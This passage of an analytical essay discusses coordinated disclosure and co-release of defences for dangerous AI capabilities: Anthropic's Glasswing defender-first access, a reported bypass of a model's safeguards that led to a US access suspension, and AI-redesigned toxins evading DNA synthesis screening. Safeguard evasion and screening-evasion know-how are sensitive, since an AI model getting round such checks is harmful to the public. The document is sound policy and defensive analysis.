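- CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) followed 332 exploited flaws on its customers' and users' machines. Attacks on 36% of them began within a day and on another 27% within a week.
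- VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of the year. For 23%, exploitation began on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. For 30%, the first evidence came more than a year after publication.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which flaws each company includes. VulnCheck adds old flaws to its list when evidence of exploitation first appears, which skews its figures towards longer delays. Even so, its median delay fell from 120 days to 80 (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). All these figures leave out the flaws that nobody exploits, which are the great majority.

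A company that installs updates once a month will be too late for many of the flaws that attackers use. Releasing a patch also releases information that helps attackers exploit the flaw. That was tolerable when they needed weeks to learn from a patch, but it is much less so now. Silvanovich urges vendors to speed up installation or protect users in other ways in the meantime, such as by temporarily switching off the vulnerable feature.

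### Publishing the attack as well

Security researchers often publish a working demonstration of a flaw, called a proof of concept, and some publish general tools for breaking into networks. They have argued for years about whether they should publish either.

Project Zero defends its proofs of concept in its FAQ. They usually cover only one step of an attack, so a criminal would still have to do substantial work, and anyone able to do that work could probably find another flaw. Defenders can use the code to check that a patch works and to recognise attacks. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, describes how VulnCheck staff run exploits against test systems, write detection rules from what they see and then try to evade those rules. But the quality of public exploits is falling. VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026. Fakes made with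 AI are now common for well-known flaws, and a defender in a hurry can waste hours on them.

Publishing general attack tools is harder to defend. Companies hire "red teams" to attack them as a criminal would, and red teams need realistic tools. Critics reply that publishing these tools saves criminals the work of building their own. The history of Cobalt Strike, a commercial red-team product that criminals use in pirated copies, supports this criticism. Its main component turned up in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations in 2021. Help Net Security reports that its share had fallen to 2% by 2025. Between those years, Google published rules for detecting old versions, and the product's owner and Microsoft went to court to shut down servers running pirated copies. The fall doesn't prove that these measures reduced crime, because criminals may have switched to other tools.

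A patch does little against a tool like Cobalt Strike, which mostly helps intruders who have already got in. Defenders need rules that recognise the tool itself. In one well-known case, the owner of such a tool gave defenders these rules on the day they learned of the danger.

On 8 December 2020 the American security company FireEye announced that hackers, probably working for a government, had stolen its red-team tools. With the announcement it published more than 300 detection rules, in formats that common security software could load, and a list of the flaws that the tools exploited, all of which were already public. FireEye didn't know whether the thieves meant to use the tools or publish them, and had seen no sign of either.

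FireEye's release of detection rules for its stolen tools is about as literal an example of co-release as exists, though FireEye hadn't chosen to release the tools themselves. As a security company that had the tools' source code and knew how they behaved, it was unusually well placed to respond. Even so, a detection rule recognises only what its author anticipated, and a thief with the source code can rewrite the tools to avoid detection. No wave of attacks with the stolen tools followed, so the case doesn't show how much the rules helped.

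An earlier theft did much more damage. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a free patch for the most dangerous of them a month before. In May, the WannaCry worm used that tool to infect more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Many organisations had not installed the patch, although it had been available for two months.

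### What has become law

For most of its history, coordinated disclosure was a custom. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, makes parts of it compulsory for nearly everyone who sells products containing software. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

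The remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy, and will have to fix flaws "without delay" and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't set a number of days for a fix, so researchers' deadlines will still matter.

In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security experts objected to the 24-hour warning because governments would accumulate a list of unpatched flaws, which spies might steal or the governments themselves might exploit. Lawmakers kept the time limit but let the authority that receives a warning delay sharing it with other countries for security reasons. The duty applies only to flaws under attack, so every flaw on the list is already known to at least one attacker. China's 2021 rules require companies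 to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, even if no one is exploiting them.

None of these duties requires the customer to install anything, but in November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws on its list of those known to have been exploited. Each flaw has a deadline, usually within two weeks for new ones. A government can give its own agencies such an order much more easily than a legislature can impose one on every hospital and bank.

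### What a general AI capability lacks

Coordinated disclosure works because the researcher in the phone example knows which company wrote the faulty code. A cloned voice exploits people's trust instead of faulty code, so there is no such company to notify.

A patch also closes a particular hole, and the researcher can rerun the attack to confirm that it no longer works. With a voice detector, the developer can never say that the repair is finished, because forgers keep adapting.

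Project Zero's threat to publish at its deadline is credible because the team controls the information, loses nothing by publishing, and has carried out the threat dozens of times. A company with a new voice cloner already wants to release it, so announcing a release date would put no pressure on the company. It would pressure the banks, which would have to prepare for a product they had no part in making. A co-release duty is meant to put pressure on the company.

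The duty also gives the work to a different party. Project Zero's researchers often suggest a patch, but they don't have to write one, and only the vendor can test it and send it to users. A rule requiring Google to repair every Apple flaw it found before mentioning it would leave many flaws unrepaired. Requiring an AI developer to fix the weaknesses its product exposes at banks has the same problem.

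Coordinated disclosure suits some AI capabilities better than others. When a model finds flaws in specific programs, each flaw has a vendor that can patch it, so the developer can report it privately and set a deadline. This addresses the flaws the developer has found, but not those that other people will find once they have the model.

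## Claude Mythos and early access for defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said it did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave defenders access before anyone else to reduce the number of flaws left for attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners that would use the model for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

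Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it sets the model's price. The credits covered computing, while the much smaller donation was meant to help the people who maintain open-source software.

### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the project, from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. A week later it released a model of the same class to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, sends questions on risky topics to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happens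 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

| Who | First access to a model of this class | Lead over the public |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | 7 April, or several weeks earlier for many | Two to three months |
| Organisations added in June | 2 June at the earliest | A week at most |
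| Everyone else | 9 June, with safeguards | None |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it still had not developed the safeguards it needed. It later said that its staff, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a way to broadly disable them.

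If Fable's safeguards work, the partners' head start is longer than the table shows. A criminal who subscribes to Fable 5 does not get the security skills that the partners have had since April, so by early December their lead had reached eight months. If someone can get around the safeguards, the lead was only two or three months.

On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave no details in writing, but Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, this method had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It added that other public models could find the same flaws and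 that defenders use such abilities every day. Safeguards in this field are generally difficult to design because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person means to repair it or exploit it.

The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored access worldwide. Fable 5 came back with an additional classifier, a program that screens requests. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique that had prompted the controls. Defenders had also lost access to Mythos 5 for more than two weeks, though Anthropic's other models, presumably including Mythos Preview, stayed available.

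Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement. *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* (Kelly, 2026) reported the first upgrade in early September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the second on 9 November. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can now apply for Mythos. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader programme with three levels of access for vetted security teams.

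### What the partners found

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). In about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and most had found hundreds each. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

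Outsiders can't check the total of 10,000, because flaws that a company finds and fixes in its own products don't appear in Anthropic's public records. The severity ratings are also doubtful. In a separate search of open-source software, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. When security firms (and in a few cases Anthropic) examined 1,752 of these, 91% were real flaws but only 62% were high or critical.

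Maintainers, who look after open-source projects, were stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and a maintainer had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% of them those ratings. If the partners' total relies on the model's own ratings, it is probably too high as well.

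### What the 217 fixes count

The open-source search is the part of the project that outsiders can follow. Anthropic (2026) maintains a dashboard that shows how many findings have reached each stage. These are the totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Examined by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
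| Reported to maintainers after examination | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. At first, each entry contains little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed the text.

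Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted the entries in this ledger, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the breakdown. Of 7,349 entries, Anthropic had withdrawn 419, marked 1,654 as duplicates, and not yet reported 193. The rest were 4,866 flaws it had reported but not marked as fixed, and 217 it had marked as fixed.

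KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that the 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger are among the 629 counted as patched on the dashboard. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the project has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied. The ledger seems to lag behind. Between Garrity's reviews in September and November, its count rose by 15, from 202 to 217, while the dashboard's rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

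The patch rate depends even more on which total is used. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, gets a rate of 0.6%, and calls the result "a staggering failure". But maintainers can't be blamed for not fixing flaws that nobody has reported to them. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, maintainers had patched 12%. Many of those reports were also recent. About 2,800 appeared in the ledger as reported only after the September review, and researchers customarily give maintainers 90 days.

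Even so, 12% is low. In May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) was puzzled that they had patched so few. Anthropic gave three reasons: most of the 90-day periods had barely started, it had probably missed fixes that projects released without announcing them, and its reports were adding work for people who already had too much. By November, the first reason no longer applied to the reports from May, though there were thousands of newer reports.

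Garrity's argument about duplicates is weaker. He takes their rise to 1,654 as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the increase mainly suggests poor sorting. The 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for his concern. The duplicated work wasted effort but did no harm, because those flaws were already fixed.

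### Is patching now the limit?

Many candidate vulnerabilities get stuck before anyone installs a fix. More than 31,000 of the 37,966 had not been reviewed by an outside firm. Anthropic wrote in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It therefore started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports, without human review, to projects that request them.

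The service moves the work of checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 25 he had assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings are real, but that figure covers only the findings that outside firms examined, and it includes flaws that were already known or that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Both figures can be right, because reports without human review are likely to be worse.

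KIberblick's founder, Patrick Cornelißen, runs a much smaller search that also uses AI. His team checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. The team had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen chose the projects and did the counting himself, and 15 projects are far easier to handle than 680. Still, his result suggests that maintainers fix more when they receive fewer, better reports.

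Large companies have fixed far more flaws than open-source projects. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Anthropic says that businesses using its scanning product, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. It attributes the difference largely to businesses repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a confidential exchange of reports.

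Patching capacity therefore limits volunteer projects much more than it limits companies with paid engineers. Co-release rules that only require developers to give defenders early access would help companies like Microsoft most. Projects like curl would benefit more from someone's time to help with patching.

Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. But Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 seldom produced a complete repair. They gave the models varying instructions for patching six serious, complicated flaws and accepted a patch only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added checks that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six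 difficult flaws are a small and unrepresentative sample, and newer models may do better, but for now an engineer has to review each patch.

Slow repair removes most of the benefit of finding flaws faster, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows. In the earlier example with ten flaws, which assumed the defender repaired every flaw it found, a tool that doubled the defender's effort cut the attacker's expected zero-days from 1.6 to 1.2. If the defender repairs only 12% of the flaws it finds and the attacker can still use the rest, the same tool cuts the attacker's expected usable flaws only from 1.95 to 1.90.

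### Has early access prevented attacks?

By mid-November, more than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

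VulnCheck traced 442 of the year's catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of that total, and knew of attackers exploiting two of them. At the general rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about six. Garrity concludes that the flaws are not very useful to attackers and that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But one would also expect low exploitation if early access worked, because a flaw that a defender finds and patches first is less useful to an attacker. A difference of four flaws is too small to show which explanation is right, and the count leaves out everything the partners fixed in their own products.

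A better test would compare attacks on software that partners searched early with attacks on similar software that they didn't. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the evidence that Glasswing reduced harm is mostly the repairs, such as Mozilla's 271.

### Other ways to restrict the capability

OpenAI also vets defenders, but it made ChatGPT 5.5 available to the public as well. Security professionals accepted into its Trusted Access for Cyber programme could use the model with different guardrails. In June, OpenAI also started Project Daybreak to repair flaws with partners. Vetted users get fewer refusals than the public does, so they keep an advantage only while the public version's safeguards work. Anthropic has used much the same approach since it released Fable 5.

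A developer can also try to keep hacking skills out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model still scored 48 points higher than the old one.

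The rest of the gain probably came from general ability. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to its strength in coding and reasoning, which no developer wants to remove. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training but still used monitoring to pass risky exchanges to an older model.

Moonshot couldn't rely on monitoring, because it published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Anything left out of a model's training is still missing after someone downloads it, though a user with enough skill and computing power can add it through further training. Moonshot also can't switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

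Anthropic can decide when to release Mythos, but its partners' head start lasts only until attackers get a comparable model from anyone, and an open-weight release can give them one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. On that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. Kimi's weights appeared seven months after Glasswing began, though its score on one hacking test isn't enough to establish that it can match Mythos Preview.

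A law that required six months of defender-first access would provide less than six months of protection if a developer outside its reach published similar weights after three months. The rest of the waiting period would then delay honest customers without delaying attackers. A fixed period is easier to enforce, but a rule that ended the wait once an equivalent model was public would avoid that extra delay.

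### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

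Most of the flaws found in Glasswing are each a mistake in a single program, which that program's maintainers can correct. A weakness in the mathematics affects every program that relies on it, and no vendor can correct the mathematics itself. But in this case a replacement already existed. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect them.

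The new standards still had to be adopted. Both companies had expected this to take several years for their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Even such rich and well-informed organisations may therefore need almost seven months after the announcement. A hospital that buys its software from a dozen suppliers has to wait for all of them to adopt the standards.

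A duty to release a countermeasure would have added nothing here, since the countermeasure had been public for more than two years. Most organisations had no pressing reason to install it until the companies warned them. The warning came from testing models before release, which a law could also require.

Constantin (2026) reported on 6 December, in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, that the companies will not publish their methods. They have not named the affected algorithms either. This secrecy harms defenders less than usual because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak, but it leaves them unable to tell which systems to convert first.

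The government's warnings made this harder. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*. The mixed messages unsettled markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography was imminent.

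### Who gets protected first

The Rupture Brief complains that knowledge of where cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Critics can make the same complaint about Glasswing. Anthropic decided which organisations would get Mythos Preview, and so whose systems would be searched first. Organisations it left out had no public body to appeal to.

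Anthropic's reply is partly that somebody has to choose who gets access, because a model open to every defender is also open to attackers. It said it chose the organisations it added in June because a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and in most cases could affect more than 100 million people. At the launch, it also suggested that an independent body might be the best place for such work in the medium term. An independent body would answer the objection to private selection better than any criterion Anthropic sets for itself, but eight months after the launch the company was still deciding who qualified.

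People outside the United States had reason to feel left out. All eleven named launch partners are American. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but ten days later the US government barred foreign nationals from the newer models. A foreign power company that had built its defences around Mythos 5 would have suddenly lost access to it. Still, many of the benefits cross borders. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, for example, users in Kenya get the same update as users in California.

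Small projects also benefit. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to 680 of them. But a report does not help a maintainer who has no time to act on it, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page states that the free service is for established, critical projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This spares overworked volunteers from more unchecked reports, but it makes the projects with the least capacity the least likely to get the faster service.

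Anthropic said in June that it intended to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and it has funded a group that helps maintainers sort their reports. It has acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had given early access to about 200 organisations.

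## Updating DNA synthesis screening before publishing a protein design risk

In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft discovered that AI could redesign toxins so that the software that screens DNA orders no longer recognised them. They told the people who could fix the software, spent ten months helping them, and published two years after the discovery. Such a fix only has to reach the companies that make DNA, whereas a fix to a web browser has to reach millions of machines.

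### How DNA companies check their orders

A gene is a stretch of DNA that tells a cell which protein to build. A laboratory that wants to study a protein can send the gene's sequence to a DNA company and receive the DNA within days. AI can design a new protein, but a cell can't produce it until someone makes the DNA, so DNA companies are a natural place to check for misuse.

DNA synthesis companies check both the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and staff review the close matches. The companies also ask who is ordering and why, because the risk depends on the customer and the purpose as well as the sequence, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. A vaccine institute may have a good reason to order part of a virus, while a customer with no laboratory probably doesn't. According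 to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private groups began building this system after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and DNA companies used the software voluntarily.

Comparing sequences works well when a dangerous protein resembles one already in the database. Natural ones usually do, because related proteins descend from a common ancestor. But a protein's effect depends largely on its shape, and very different sequences can produce nearly the same shape. AI design tools can suggest thousands of such sequences. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Screening can miss these sequences, just as software that looks for copied sentences can miss a paraphrase.

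### What the Microsoft team tested

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann first tried this with ricin, a plant toxin, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety. Almost all of their redesigned versions passed the screening. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them at the workshop that they probably shouldn't distribute their paper.

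Horvitz and Wittmann alerted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and biosecurity experts in the US government. They then organised a larger test with four developers of screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the results. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the team used three open-source AI models to design 76,080 variants of 72 proteins, mostly toxins. Nobody made any of the proteins. Another AI tool predicted how the variants would fold, which helped the team judge which ones were most likely to work. The screening developers ran the sequences through their software, updated it and tested it again.

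Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the tools flagged nearly all the natural proteins. The figures for the variants come from eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* and from an earlier version of the paper, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*:

| What the tools screened | Share flagged |
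|---|---|
| Natural proteins | Nearly all |
| AI variants, one tool before its update | About 23% |
| AI variants, average after the updates | 72% |
| Variants most likely to work, average after the updates | 97% |

The 23% is for a single tool and the 72% is an average across tools, so the difference between them doesn't measure the typical improvement. The 97% is the most useful figure because it covers only the variants most likely to work, and a variant that no longer folds like the toxin is probably harmless. The updated tools still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work.

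How dangerous those 3% are is unknown. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that only laboratory work could settle this, and that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. Scientists at the US standards agency NIST, working with some of the same team, tested harmless proteins instead. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues concluded that the AI tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. The weakness in the screening was real, but exploiting it in 2025 would have been harder than the first test suggested. That was more than a year ago, and design tools may have improved since.

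Attempts at misuse also seem to be very rare. Twist Bioscience, a large DNA company, told reporters that it had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. If almost nobody was trying to order a toxin, the update may not have stopped anyone yet, and its value is in preventing a rare attack that could be very harmful. This rarity also means that staff may have to review many harmless orders for each dangerous one they find. At a company that takes 100,000 orders a year, each percentage point added to the false positive rate gives staff about 1,000 more harmless orders to review.

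Horvitz (2026) reported a harder test of the four updated tools in a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz still calls for new approaches. One candidate is to predict what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles, and *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, whose effects are the easiest to model.

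### Why the repair came before the news

The team took its method from coordinated disclosure, which suited this case. The weakness was in particular programs with known owners, who wanted to fix it and could test whether their fixes worked. DNA companies already ran these programs on every order, so adoption was quick, and hospitals and the public didn't have to install anything. Horvitz says in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the team waited to publish until companies had widely adopted the updates.

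The update protects only against orders placed with companies that screen. The US think tank IFP estimates in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. It also finds that a small number of providers make most of the complex genes, which makes that share easier to reach than it would be in an industry with thousands of providers.

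The case differs from a co-release duty because the team held back news of the danger, while the AI models that created it were already public. Microsoft itself had published one of them about a month before the workshop. Under a co-release duty, it would have had to test that model's designs against screening software first, and perhaps wait ten months for the updates. The wait would have achieved little on its own, since anyone could already download similar models from other developers. But a duty that applied to all new design tools could work well, and it could require developers to send sample designs to the screening companies a few months before release.

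### Who may see the details

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it lacked the details other scientists would need to reproduce the work. Those details could also help someone repeat it to cause harm.

The solution was to publish the paper but restrict the sensitive data and software. Researchers who want them apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and state their identity, employer and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the risk has subsided, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

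Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the tiered access system permanently. Few university laboratories could afford to do that for one paper, so others will adopt this approach only if funders or journals pay for shared organizations to control access. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage hazardous information.

### The H5N1 papers and the policies that followed

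Biologists needed such a system in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a virus based on H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, and both groups wanted to publish their work. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two flu papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year. Supporters of full publication argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Opponents doubted that this would help enough to justify the risk. Officials considered giving the details only to vetted scientists, but experts at a World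 Health Organization meeting in February 2012 judged that nobody could set up such a system quickly. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers, and the journals had published both in full by June.

The dispute was about whether to publish the papers. Nobody proposed releasing a countermeasure with them, because nothing comparable to a software update existed. The policies that followed addressed whether to do such research at all. It is called dual-use research because the same knowledge can help doctors and attackers. In March 2012, the US government ordered its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. It stopped funding some experiments on flu and two coronaviruses in 2014, then resumed funding in 2017 with a special review for work that might create a pandemic pathogen.

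The current policy dates from July 2026 and is much stricter. It ends federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the policy, lists seven banned categories, including helping a pathogen evade the immune system and reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu. An independent board, instead of the agencies funding the research, will now review borderline projects. Scientists who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The policy also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to the title of Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

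Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted tighter oversight, thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the bans will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

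As these criticisms suggest, withholding research can delay defences, because work that reveals a danger is often also a step towards countering it. A co-release duty is meant to avoid this problem. By its terms, the policy doesn't ban the development of essential medical countermeasures, but scientists can't always predict whether the ban will cover an experiment. In 2025, the government suspended 40 projects as possibly dangerous. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

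### Screening becomes a condition of funding

The United States has instead made voluntary DNA screening steadily more compulsory. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that told federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that an executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

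NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with NIST-verified software, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

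NIST will also attack the screening tools to look for weaknesses. Microsoft's team did this once, on its own initiative, and NIST would make it a regular public task. But under the policy, this work depends on available funding, and Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the money will come. Endy still calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy and said it would make misuse harder.

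The rules don't bind privately funded buyers, and a future president can change them. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one of the bills, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, which would make all companies that sell to US customers screen their orders and undergo audits and simulated attacks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that such a rule could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to meet it to sell in the United States. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

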